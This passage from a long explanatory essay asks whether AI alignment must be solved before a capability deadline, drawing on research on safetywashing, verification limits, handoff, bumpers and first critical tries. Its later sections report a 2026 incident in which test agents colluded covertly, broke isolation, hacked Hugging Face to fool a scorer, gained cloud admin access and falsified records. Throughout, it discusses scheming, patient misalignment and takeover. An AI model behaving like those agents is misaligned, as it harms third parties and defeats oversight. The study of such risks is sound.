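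Other alignment methods have had similar effects. *Alignment and capabilities* mentions a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving and others at OpenAI that proposed debate between AI systems as a way to keep them aligned. In the paper's experiment, debate also made image classification more accurate.

Even purely theoretical work can advance both alignment and capabilities. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that their research might make it easier to design intelligent systems in general, though they expected it to help alignment more. MIRI reports that DeepMind's founders saw Shane Legg's thesis, which described a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, as one of four signs that it was time to start building general AI.

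### Safety scores and capability scores

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure how distinct progress on safety is from progress on capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then gave each model a single capability score, using the weighted combination of test scores that varied most across the models. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the results.

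They then compared the models' capability ranking with their rankings on various safety tests. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings match exactly, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
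|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
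| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

A company could therefore train a larger model, report better results on several of these safety tests and present the improvement as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing", whether or not the company intends to mislead anyone.

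Whether a safety property appears separate from capability can depend on how it is measured. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent sure. On one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, language models' results had a 95.5 percent correlation with their accuracy. On another, which isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy, the correlation was only 20.1 percent.

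In the 2024 study, more capable models were better at recognizing moral considerations but flattered users more. This pattern in the table resembles a distinction Soares and Fallenstein drew ten years earlier. They wrote that a system clever enough to work out what its makers intended would still need a design that made it pursue those intentions. Ren and colleagues caution against relying on a distinction between moral knowledge and behavior without testing it, and three tests are too few to establish that distinction.

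These figures come from models released in 2024 or earlier, some of them very small by present standards, so the correlations may have changed. Some alignment research may also have succeeded even where the correlation is high, because the correlation doesn't separate its effects from those of using a larger model. And most of the tests measure the quality of answers, which is a poor guide to how an agent behaves when it could misbehave without being caught. The study is therefore stronger evidence that progress on alignment is hard to measure than evidence about whether researchers can make that progress separately.

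### Which kind the argument needs

Premise 3 can hold even if alignment and capability research overlap and alignment research also advances capability. A method that brings T_A forward by two years and T_C forward by six months makes it more likely that alignment is solved first. Soares's objection applies when the method speeds up only work that can be done in parallel, because T_A then stays the same while T_C still comes six months sooner.

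The more important question is whether alignment work can be done before capable AI is built. The strong form of the argument requires that researchers can solve alignment before AI reaches the capability threshold, and the record so far gives little evidence that they can do this by theory alone. The weak form requires only that some early work turns out to be useful later, as RLHF did.

At the other extreme, suppose that only late work counts. The deadline stays the same, but researchers can use only the last stretch before it, when models resemble the dangerous ones. In the example with ten years of work and six years to the threshold, suppose that stretch lasts two years. If researchers can do nothing useful before then, they have to work five times as fast as they do now. If they can complete four years' worth of work beforehand, six years' worth remains, and they need to work only three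 times as fast.

Some capabilities researchers say that they are hurrying toward powerful AI to give alignment researchers something to study, and that they will stop just short of building it. Reaching that point sooner does not lengthen the time left after it, and Soares doubts that there will be much, because several groups tend to make the same discovery at once, researchers publish their ideas, and companies guard their secrets badly.

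*Endgame Safety for AGI* uses the term "Endgame Safety" for work that has to wait until the final stage, and argues that researchers can usefully work on many other problems now. If a safety project depends on an unanswered question about capabilities, it advises the researcher to leave that question to others, who will eventually answer it, and meanwhile to do something else or plan for each possible answer.

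If only research done during the last stretch counts, a slowdown then would help more than an equal delay beforehand. Adding a year to a two-year stretch gives researchers 50% more time. But if Soares is right that some of the work has to be done in sequence and takes 25 years, an extra year at the end helps only people who started decades earlier.

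## Can alignment ever be finished?

The race between T_A and T_C assumes that alignment has a completion date. Gerrit Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that no such date exists, because people disagree about what AI should be aligned with, nobody can guarantee in general that a system will be aligned, and individually aligned systems can still do serious harm together. He accepts that developers can achieve narrow goals under restricted conditions.

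### A target that moves

People's values conflict, even in small matters. Researchers who tried to remove gender bias from a computer's representation of words wanted to break the link between "receptionist" and "female" but keep the one between "queen" and "female". Somebody had to decide which links were stereotypes and which were part of a word's meaning.

Values also change, and AI may help change them. If people work with AI agents for years, they may come to accept decisions from them that they would once have resented. The same system would then be better aligned by the new values, although nobody had improved it. Großmann calls this "performative target shift". He thinks Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling's proposal to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process is more plausible than looking for one correct set of values. But people would then have to agree on what makes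 a process fair.

This is mainly an objection to aligning AI with human values. The deadline argument requires less if alignment means doing what developers or users intend. Intentions can be vague too, and Großmann warns that people can call almost any bad result "unintended" afterwards. He wants people to set the target in advance, much as negligence law judges an action by what people could have known at the time.

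In his opening example, however, a better definition of human values would not have helped, because the intention was clear enough. While OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face, one of them wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", then decided to continue because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same.

### What no program can check

Even with a precise target, no program can inspect every AI system and correctly report whether it will always behave safely. This follows from a version of Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every other program, whether that program will eventually stop.

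The alignment of an arbitrary AI model is undecidable, which means that no procedure gives the right answer in every case. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a general form of the following argument. Suppose a perfect safety checker existed. For any harmless program P, someone could design an AI that runs P and does something dangerous as soon as P finishes. This AI is safe only if P never stops, so the checker could be used to find out whether P stops. No program can determine that for every P, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

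A neural network of fixed size that reads inputs of limited length is easier to check in principle, because a computer could try every input. But 300 yes-or-no inputs have 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Cleverer methods don't have to try them all, but for common kinds of network, nobody knows a method that stays fast in the worst case, even for simple properties. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) combines the two obstacles in a theorem that no checking procedure for highly expressive AI can be infallible, cover every case and run in a practical amount of time all at once.

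These results rule out a single checker that works on every system, but many individual systems are easy to check, such as a program that prints a greeting and stops. The same limits apply to ordinary software, and engineers still verify some critical programs by writing them in a form they can analyze.

Developers can also give up one of the three requirements. A checker that can answer "don't know" can be fast and never wrong. Developers who relied on it would have to discard some safe systems, which costs money but endangers nobody. Melo and colleagues propose building AI from operations already proved to be aligned, so that the whole system is guaranteed to be aligned too.

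Developers of today's leading models train a huge network and then try to find out what they have made, so the limits on checking an arbitrary system apply to them more than to an engineer who designs for verification. Großmann acknowledges that the theorems allow for success in restricted cases, but he relies on them because a general guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases too. The deadline argument, however, is about the particular systems people will build, and researchers could align those without a method that works on every possible system.

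Experiments on existing models are more worrying than the theorems. Großmann cites Kale and colleagues, who found that monitoring becomes less reliable when AI agents know about it. Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on texts describing how safety evaluations work, and the models then refused more harmful requests on safety tests. Developers could mistake a change like this for an improvement in alignment.

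### One failure in a million

If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it a billion times, they should expect a thousand failures. Whether this is acceptable depends on what a failure does. If each one costs $1,000, the total is $1 million, or a tenth of a cent per use, and the operator can insure against it. If a single failure could kill everyone, the system is far too dangerous to use.

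When the chance of failure in each use is p and the failures are independent, the chance of getting through n uses without any is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).

In the example this is e^(−1,000), which is practically zero. To keep the chance of even one failure below 1 percent over a billion uses, p would have to be no more than about one in 100 billion. Testing alone could hardly establish this, because developers would need about 300 billion tests without a failure to be 95 percent confident that p is that low.

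Großmann concludes that making individual failures rare does not solve the problem in practice. He adds that an AI that can copy itself could spread a single failure to many systems, and that competition may favor systems that perform well even if they are less aligned.

But most uses of AI give it no opportunity to cause a catastrophe. Suppose one use in a million gives it that opportunity, and failures occur at random. A billion uses then produce a thousand failures as before, but only 0.001 catastrophic ones on average. Restricting what AI can access therefore greatly reduces the risk of catastrophic accidents.

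It helps less against the kind of misalignment that worries MIRI. A system that behaves well until it can get away with behaving badly could have a very low average failure rate up to that point, but it will fail in exactly the uses where failure matters most. The calculation would change again if people could repair the damage from a serious failure.

### Aligned parts and a misaligned whole

Großmann describes an experiment in which Shen and colleagues built organizations of AI agents from models that Anthropic had trained to follow a set of ethical principles. The organizations were better than single agents at achieving business goals, but their solutions followed the principles less well. De Marzo and colleagues simulated agents that each had a default opinion and tended to conform, and found that conformity could push the whole group toward the opposite opinion.

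Großmann infers that people must establish alignment again at every level, first for the single system, then for the group, then for the group together with the people and institutions around it. He concedes that none of these studies shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so the experiments leave open whether perfectly aligned agents would do the same.

Some of Großmann's other examples don't require a misaligned system. Public agencies can read the comments people send them partly because writing comments takes effort. If AI removes that effort, an agency may receive far more comments than it can read, even if every AI system does what its user asked. Many defenders of the deadline argument can accept this, since they claim only that alignment is necessary. To those who care only about catastrophes, Großmann replies that nobody can identify all the catastrophic risks in advance,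 because small changes in a society can combine and cross thresholds.

### How safe is safe enough?

People usually stop working on a safety problem when the risk is low enough, and they could do the same with AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers justify training or deploying a system with a structured argument that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One of the four kinds of argument the paper discusses is that the system can't cause one. A developer who can show this doesn't have to prove anything about the system's goals, but the argument will stop working as capabilities grow.

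The threshold for calling alignment finished could be set anywhere. The early essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* mentions a very low one, building an AI that can perform some extraordinarily advanced technical task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. The essay rejects this as too minimal.

The standard in Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, safe access to a minimal superintelligence, is stricter. It still does not require the system's motives to be perfect, or developers who use the safety methods to keep up with the most reckless rivals. The superintelligence might then report that it cannot find a safe way to build anything stronger. This would be a setback, but Carlsmith points out that people working without it would not have done any better.

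Another approach is to calculate the risk. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues published a proposal for this called Guaranteed Safe AI. Developers would need a mathematical model of the world, a precise specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. The verifier would produce a quantitative guarantee, for instance that the AI's chance of breaking the specification is below one in a million.

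Großmann objects that the guarantee is only as good as the world model and the specification. Let q be the probability that either of them leaves out something important, and p the proven chance of failure if they don't. The most that anyone can then say is that

risk ≤ q + p.

If q is 1 percent and p is one in a million, the guarantee limits the risk only to about 1 percent. A better verifier reduces only p. The approach should therefore work best for systems whose surroundings people understand well, such as a machine with a few known controls, and worst for an agent that acts freely in the world.

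### Finished as knowing how to continue

Alignment might also count as solved when people know they can maintain it. Each more capable generation of AI would still need new work, but people would have good reason to expect that work to succeed every time.

This is a demanding standard. If the chance of failure is 1 percent in every generation, the chance of surviving a hundred generations is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If the chance of failure starts at 1 percent and halves with each generation, the total risk never exceeds 2 percent, however many generations follow. But the risk has to fall fast enough. If it is 1 percent in the first generation, 1/2 percent in the second, 1/3 percent in the third and so on, it shrinks toward zero, yet the chance of an eventual failure still approaches 100 percent as the generations continue.

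kaarelh, in *alignment is infinite*, doubts that any fixed method could provide such security. New ways of thinking keep appearing, and people can seldom understand one before it is at least close to coming into use. A bright person in 1900 could hardly have identified the internet as something to manage and then worked out how. For kaarelh, the "big alignment problem" of making things go well through endless gains in intelligence therefore has no end, any more than mathematics does.

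But kaarelh also describes small alignment problems that can be finished. One is to create some system that is smarter than present-day humanity and acceptable to create. Another is to end the current period of unusually high risk from AI, which people could do by understanding the danger and banning the technology. A deadline can apply to problems like these even if the big one lasts forever.

### Handing over the rest

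People might not have to do the endless part of alignment work themselves. *The Checklist*, an outline of what success at AI safety would involve, describes a final stage at which automated systems are better placed than people to do any remaining safety research. It also warns that if people haven't decisively solved the main safety problems by then, they probably won't be able to recover from major errors.

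In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt explains how such a handoff might work. AI systems would do almost all the work of developing more capable and better-aligned successors. The AIs would also deal with outside dangers, such as rival AI projects, and make the strategic decisions. They would remain open to correction by some group of people, who would still decide how the world is governed in the long run.

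The first of these systems could have faults. Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", a condition in which a system is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors more so. The basin is like a bowl, where a ball released at any point inside rolls to the bottom. A system that starts with worse faults is like a ball released outside the bowl, and it may pass those faults on or magnify them.

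Greenblatt suggests aiming for systems that match the best human experts in safety research and judgment, and handing over to ones not much more capable than the job requires. Less capable systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme, meaning to pretend to be aligned while working against their developers. They could still be very fast. At 30 times human speed, a system would finish the 25 years of sequential research in Soares's example in ten months, unless slow experiments held it up.

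Greenblatt gives AI systems that get a good start perhaps more than a 90 percent chance of managing the risks, even with a lead of only about a month over rivals. That estimate leaves out much of the danger, because a good start already requires systems that are not scheming. If the chance of a good start were 40 percent, for example, the plan would succeed about 36 percent of the time.

Greenblatt describes several ways it could go wrong. If the systems are scheming, they may pass every test of their behavior. He is not certain that the basin exists, and it may be very hard to reach because the systems must do good work on open-ended questions whose answers people can't check. A system that learns as efficiently as a human expert might also soon become vastly superhuman by learning from far more data than a person could, which might leave developers little or no time with systems of roughly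 human ability.

The AI systems may also run out of time. Let τ be the amount of research needed to keep AI trustworthy divided by the amount needed to make it more capable. If the remaining capabilities research would take T months by itself, the AI systems need

τT ≤ L + B,

where L is their lead over rivals in months and B is the extra time they can gain, for example by helping to negotiate an agreement. Suppose T is six months. If τ is 0.5, they need three extra months. If τ is 10, they need five years. Greenblatt thinks that τ could be negligible or as high as 10, and expects it to become small eventually.

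Finally, companies may handle the timing badly. Greenblatt worries that they will keep building more powerful systems while putting off preparations for a handoff, because a handoff sounds more frightening. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a plan for a responsible company that leads its rivals by one to 12 months. The company would stop increasing its models' general capabilities once a handoff became possible, spend most of its lead making them trustworthy, and leave the rest for the AI systems to use. With so little time, the planners consider a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome. They expect real companies to do worse, and to let control pass to AI without deciding to hand it over.

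A handoff makes the task before the deadline smaller, because people have to align a system of roughly human ability instead of a superintelligence. But at a full handoff, by Greenblatt's definition, people can no longer contain a system that turns out to be seriously misaligned, so they still face a first critical try, though earlier and with a weaker system.

### Other problems with the same deadline

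Some people who expect superintelligence think alignment is the only problem worth preparing for. They reason that a misaligned superintelligence would take over and nothing else would matter, while an aligned one could solve every other problem. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that this reasoning holds for some problems but not others.

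Under their test, people can leave a problem to aligned superintelligence if the problem will arise only once such AI can help and no good opportunity to deal with it will disappear before then. People should also start early on anything that brings the help forward, improves it or gives more people access to it.

| Problem | Can it wait? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Mostly | If AI soon speeds up the search, it will overtake the early work |
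| Nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably come late, though a few people should become experts now |
| A small group using AI to seize power | No | The group could succeed with weaker AI and then control the superintelligence |
| AI that damages public reasoning | No | The damage may come before AI can help to govern it |
| Rules for autonomous weapons and outer space | No | Governments are setting precedents now that could last for decades |
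| Officials who can't use the best AI | No | Changing rules on procurement and data security takes time |

This is Bostrom's reasoning about philosophy with a deadline, applied to each problem separately.

Some opportunities exist only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. The United States and China, for example, might each have some chance. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20 percent chance of having all of them. If value rises with the square root of a country's share, for example, the guaranteed share is worth 45 percent as much as having everything, and the gamble only 20 percent. Both countries could therefore gain by agreeing now to share. Once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would be very challenging to make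 the agreement binding.

Other work is slow however clever the AI is. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty, and politicians and chief executives often stay in office for years. If AI packs a century of technological progress into a decade, people will have much less time for each decision. At ten times the historical speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. People can postpone some problems. For instance, countries could agree not to send probes to settle space beyond the Solar System until they have had time to consider, with the help of superintelligence, how to govern it.

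Someone who thinks that misaligned AI will almost certainly take over may still put alignment first, since failure there would make the other preparations pointless. But where one more person should work also depends on how much they can achieve, and few people work on some of the other problems. Alignment also may not be the most urgent problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the danger of people using AI to seize power to arrive before the danger of AI seizing it alone, because the people would already have some power.

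## Could a failure be corrected afterwards?

Alignment has a deadline only if premise 4 is true and nobody can correct a failure after the crossing.

### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky says that people with 100 years and unlimited retries would find none of the difficulties of alignment impossible. He uses neural networks to show how long a simple solution can take to find. For decades, most networks used a complicated function, the sigmoid, to set how strongly each artificial neuron responds. Researchers eventually discovered and adopted a far simpler function that works much better, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A textbook from the future might contain equally simple methods of alignment. Without it, Yudkowsky expects people to make the "first critical try" with methods that, like the sigmoid, are more complicated and work less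 well.

In the phrase "first critical try", the try is the developers' attempt at alignment, not an AI's attempt to take over. Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* places this attempt at the first point when AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. In the simplest case, a single agent could do so. The systems may never try, but from then on people are safe only as long as the systems are not motivated to try.

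Yudkowsky and Soares give a fuller version in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which divides the development of AI into two periods, Before and After. Before, AI can neither kill everyone nor resist people's attempts to change its goals. After, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Developers have to find their methods Before, but those methods have to work After, in conditions that nobody could test in advance.

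They compare this to testing whether a co-worker called Bob would make a good dictator by putting him in charge of a town. Bob knows the townspeople can still throw him out, so his good conduct there is poor evidence of what he would do with an army.

Researchers could try to trick an AI into believing it can take over, then watch what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that researchers would need an untested theory of how the AI thinks to judge whether the fake opportunity has the same effect as a real one. The system that eventually gets the real opportunity may also be a successor that thinks differently. Designers of space probes face a similar problem, since they can test a probe on the ground but can't retrieve it after launch. They sometimes succeed the first time because they understand very well what they are building, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers do not.

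### How much good behavior proves

A weak AI may behave well because it is aligned, or because misbehaving would not benefit it yet. Tests can distinguish these cases only if misaligned systems sometimes fail them.

Suppose that before any tests, people think a new system has a 60 percent chance of being aligned. They give it a 30 percent chance of being misaligned and careless, and a 10 percent chance of being misaligned and patient. Aligned and patient systems always pass the tests, while careless ones pass 10 percent of the time. If the system passes, the probabilities change as follows:

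| Kind of system | Before the tests | After it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 60% | 82% |
| Misaligned and careless | 30% | 4% |
| Misaligned and patient | 10% | 14% |

The tests cut the chance of misalignment from 40 to 18 percent, but they raise the chance that the system is patiently misaligned. More tests of the same kind would eventually rule out careless misalignment and would still leave the chance of patient misalignment at about 14 percent. How much good behavior can reassure people therefore depends on how likely they thought patient misalignment was before the tests.

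### Barak's objection

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks patient misalignment is very unlikely to go unnoticed. He accepts that AI systems could one day cause human extinction if they all turned malicious, and he doesn't expect AI to be safe by default. But he rejects the sharp division between Before and After.

Barak expects a long series of models, each slightly more capable than the last and given slightly more responsibility. He expects AI to pass human ability in hacking, biology and other fields at different times. In his version of the comparison, Bob's successors run a town, then a province, and only much later a country. People would get no warning only if every model hid its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else.

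The early models would also need strange goals. For instance, a model that already controlled a large company would have to keep pretending to be aligned so that a later model could take over the world. Several companies will be running many copies of their models, and even if every copy calculated its chances correctly, some of those that tried to escape would get caught. Barak therefore expects that if alignment fails, the harm will grow from one generation to the next, much as capabilities do, so a final disaster would come only after people had wasted many chances to prevent it.

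Others have made related objections, and *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* collects several of them. Paul Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot about alignment from trial and error. Sam Marks points out that AI systems may start to deceive people before they can do it competently. Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practicing in safer situations that are similar enough. But he recognizes that the worry about AI is that no safe situation may be similar enough.

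An invented example shows how strong Barak's case for warnings is. Suppose there will be five generations of models before one that could take over, and each has an independent 60 percent chance of showing a serious but survivable failure. The chance of no warning at all is

0.4^5 ≈ 1%.

This figure holds only if the failures are independent. If there is a 20 percent chance that all five generations can hide every serious failure, the chance of no warning rises to about 21 percent.

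The 1 percent figure also says nothing about whether the lesson from a failure will carry over to the next generation. Let c be the chance that whatever people learn from a warning is enough to align the first model that could take over, and assume that without a warning they are certain to fail. The chance of disaster is then

1 − 0.99c.

It is about 11 percent if c is 90 percent and about 50 percent if c is 50 percent. Once a warning is nearly certain, the remaining risk depends almost entirely on c.

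### A first moment all the same

Several people who replied to Barak agreed that AI will improve gradually, but argued that there would still be a first moment when a takeover would succeed.

In one thought experiment, an AI's estimate of its own chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day. If it will act only once the estimate reaches 23 percent, it behaves as well on day 22 as on day 1, then makes an all-out attempt on day 23. A cautious company might trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it acts on day 18, when its real chance is 18 percent. The company would probably stop it and learn something, but few people would choose to run an experiment with an 18 percent chance of losing control of the world.

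Another reply distinguishes the capability level at which a scheming AI can reliably avoid detection (X) from the level at which a takeover would succeed (Y). If AI reaches Y first, Barak is probably right that people will catch clumsy schemers before the danger becomes extreme. If it reaches X long before Y, researchers can study only schemers below X, but their methods have to work up to Y. Between the two levels, they can't easily tell whether a new method has removed the scheming or only made the AI better at hiding it.

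A researcher who wrote a paper with Barak about scheming expects the second situation. In this researcher's view, as models get better at recognizing tests and developers train away the misbehavior they find, the rate of observed misbehavior will fall toward zero, which will look like progress. Companies may also tolerate some misbehavior if a model is useful enough. Barak has responded to similar worries by saying that researchers can still learn from current models, even if what they learn is that the problem is getting worse.

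This exchange narrows the disagreement. If AI will ever be able to take over, there must be a first time when it can, even if its capabilities grow smoothly. But the situation then need not be very different from what came before. Someone made this point in an earlier argument with Yudkowsky by saying that a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

### Bumpers

In Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers*, the researcher Sam Bowman doubts that researchers will understand alignment well enough in time to get it right at the first attempt. He proposes many largely independent ways to detect a misaligned model, so that developers can repair it before it does irreversible harm.

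Developers would start with a pretrained model and train it to be helpful, harmless and honest. At several points they would audit it, for example by examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behavior. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the cause and retrain from an earlier stage with a change. They would release a model only when the warning signs had stopped, and would keep monitoring it afterwards. If their attempts kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and try to explain why alignment seemed out of reach.

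Anthropic has already corrected a failure on a small scale. Tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed that the model was cheating on programming tasks, and the company partly fixed this by adjusting the model's training.

The plan assumes that the warning signs will stop after a fairly small number of attempts, and that a model without warning signs is then very likely to be aligned. Bowman thinks half a dozen good methods of checking for misalignment should be enough for models at about the level of human experts. Teams of researchers would test these methods by deliberately building misaligned models and trying to get them past every check.

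The number of attempts matters because each one is another chance for a misaligned model to pass the company's checks. Suppose there are six independent checks, each of which catches 60 percent of misaligned models, and aligned models always pass. The chance that a misaligned model passes all six is 0.4^6, or about 0.4 percent. If half the company's attempts produce an aligned model, only 0.4 percent of the models that pass are misaligned. If just one attempt in 100 produces an aligned model, 29 percent of those that pass are misaligned. In that case the company would need about 70 attempts, on average, to get a model that passed, and so many failures would be a reason to distrust it.

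In practice the checks may not be independent. A model that recognizes when people are testing it might defeat several checks at once. Bowman acknowledges this kind of danger, and says that with only two or three checks and some bad luck, even a handful of attempts could be too many. With excellent versions of all the methods he lists, he thinks thousands of attempts might be possible.

If each repair means throwing away an expensive training run, the plan also requires competitors and governments to give the developer as much time as it needs. Bowman expects both assumptions to start failing once AI is much better than people at reasoning about safety. He hopes that by then aligned systems of about human ability will be doing much of the safety research, which is the idea behind a handoff. Bumpers are therefore a strategy for the period Before. They might put researchers in a much better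 position for the first critical try, but they don't remove the need for it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The attack is the best test case so far for these arguments. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software and had left out some of the safeguards it uses in its products. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to exchange messages. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack.

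The test's designers had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but believed that the automatic scorer would also check their methods. According to Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check methods, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

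OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several missed warnings. An OpenAI team noticed unauthorized messages and internet access in late May. On July 5 the company opened a security investigation into a related problem, but its leaders did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. Staff repaired the affected system and restarted the tests, but the repair also erased the messages. By July 8 the agents were communicating again, and on July 11 they broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face reported the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until July 20. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

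OpenAI investigated with help from outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who spent six days at its offices. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, so they did not assess the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's systems or the company's repairs. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, although Wijk and colleagues say they marked every removal that mattered to their conclusions. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

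Besides pausing some training, OpenAI has isolated its test systems more strictly and restricted their internet access. Automated monitors now read the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever those models use tools in training or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them.

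OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but the company improved those monitors knowing about this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how they would handle a different incident.

### A warning, but of what?

The incident was serious, people survived it easily, and the company changed its practices afterwards, all of which fit Barak's prediction. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". It was not the only failure. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

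But Barak also expected researchers to be able to measure and track collusion between AI systems. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* quotes him as saying before the incident that "we do not see very significant scheming or collusion in models". The failure did become visible before a catastrophe, but outside the laboratory and after the company had missed earlier signs.

The repair in early July is also a small test of whether people can correct a failure after seeing it. Staff fixed the security flaws, and the agents found new ones within days. OpenAI later found that rewards in an earlier training run had reinforced similar kinds of cheating, which may have contributed to the attack. The staff had treated a symptom and left a possible cause in place, which is what Bowman warns developers against. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned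 models* says the company first understood the attack mainly as a security problem and only later as a misalignment problem. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* complains that OpenAI still thinks the problem is "mostly prosaic".

Cotra is more worried about the next incident. She thinks this one was more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. The agents were trying to fool a scoring program, not people. Even so, about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained false records of what an agent had done, though only on a small scale. Agents that set out to deceive human investigators could hide much more, so Cotra doubts that people will get another warning this clear. Amodei also thinks that equally misaligned but more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months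 such a group could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

Before the investigators reported, the blogger Scott Alexander asked in *The Hugging Face Incident* whether a smarter AI would have covered its tracks. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander suggests that visible failures will give people a few extra chances, because many take a danger seriously only once it has happened. But a real superintelligence would understand this and avoid giving a warning. Alexander also thinks people should take little comfort from the attack's limited damage, just as a patient with early cancer should not relax because the first symptom is a mild cough.

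Other commentators think people are reading too much into the attack. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research suspected that some of the models had received no alignment training, in which case their behavior does not show that such training fails. He did not claim that the training would have prevented the attack. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that the real lesson is how self-serving hype leads regulators to the wrong fixes, but this was written in July, before the investigators described how the agents had cooperated. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive concluded that companies will have to solve AI safety openly and together. He has a commercial interest in this view, because his company's business depends on sharing AI openly.

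### Facts and extrapolation

Some of these disputes are about facts. OpenAI could settle Shlegeris's question by saying how it trained each model. Companies can record how often their agents misbehave, and outsiders can check whether the failures are becoming larger or better hidden. Researchers can plant misaligned models and count how many get past the bumpers. If nearly all did, that would be strong evidence against Bowman's plan. Barak's position would be stronger if misbehavior remained easy to detect as models became more capable.

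It is unclear how far such results apply to an AI that could defeat humanity. Newton's theory of gravity predicted the movements of the other planets extremely well but was slightly wrong about Mercury, which orbits where the Sun's gravity is strongest. Astronomers could not have known this from the other planets' orbits alone. Barak thinks each generation of AI will be similar enough to the last for lessons to carry over. Yudkowsky and Soares think the change that matters is that an AI gains a real opportunity to take over, and that testing weaker systems more often does not remove this change.

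Barak objects that no evidence could count against their view, because they can say that any success came from Before. Some people who replied to him did name evidence that would affect their expectations. One wanted to see models make almost no alignment errors on tasks within their abilities, or researchers gain a complete understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019. Even that would probably not change this person's overall view. Another warned that a low error rate could mislead researchers into thinking they had solved the problem.

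People can shorten the extrapolation by increasing capabilities in smaller steps and testing each model thoroughly before building the next. They can't eliminate it, because no AI they have studied so far, including the agents that broke into Hugging Face, had a realistic chance of defeating humanity.

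## Does the gradual spread of AI remove the single deadline?

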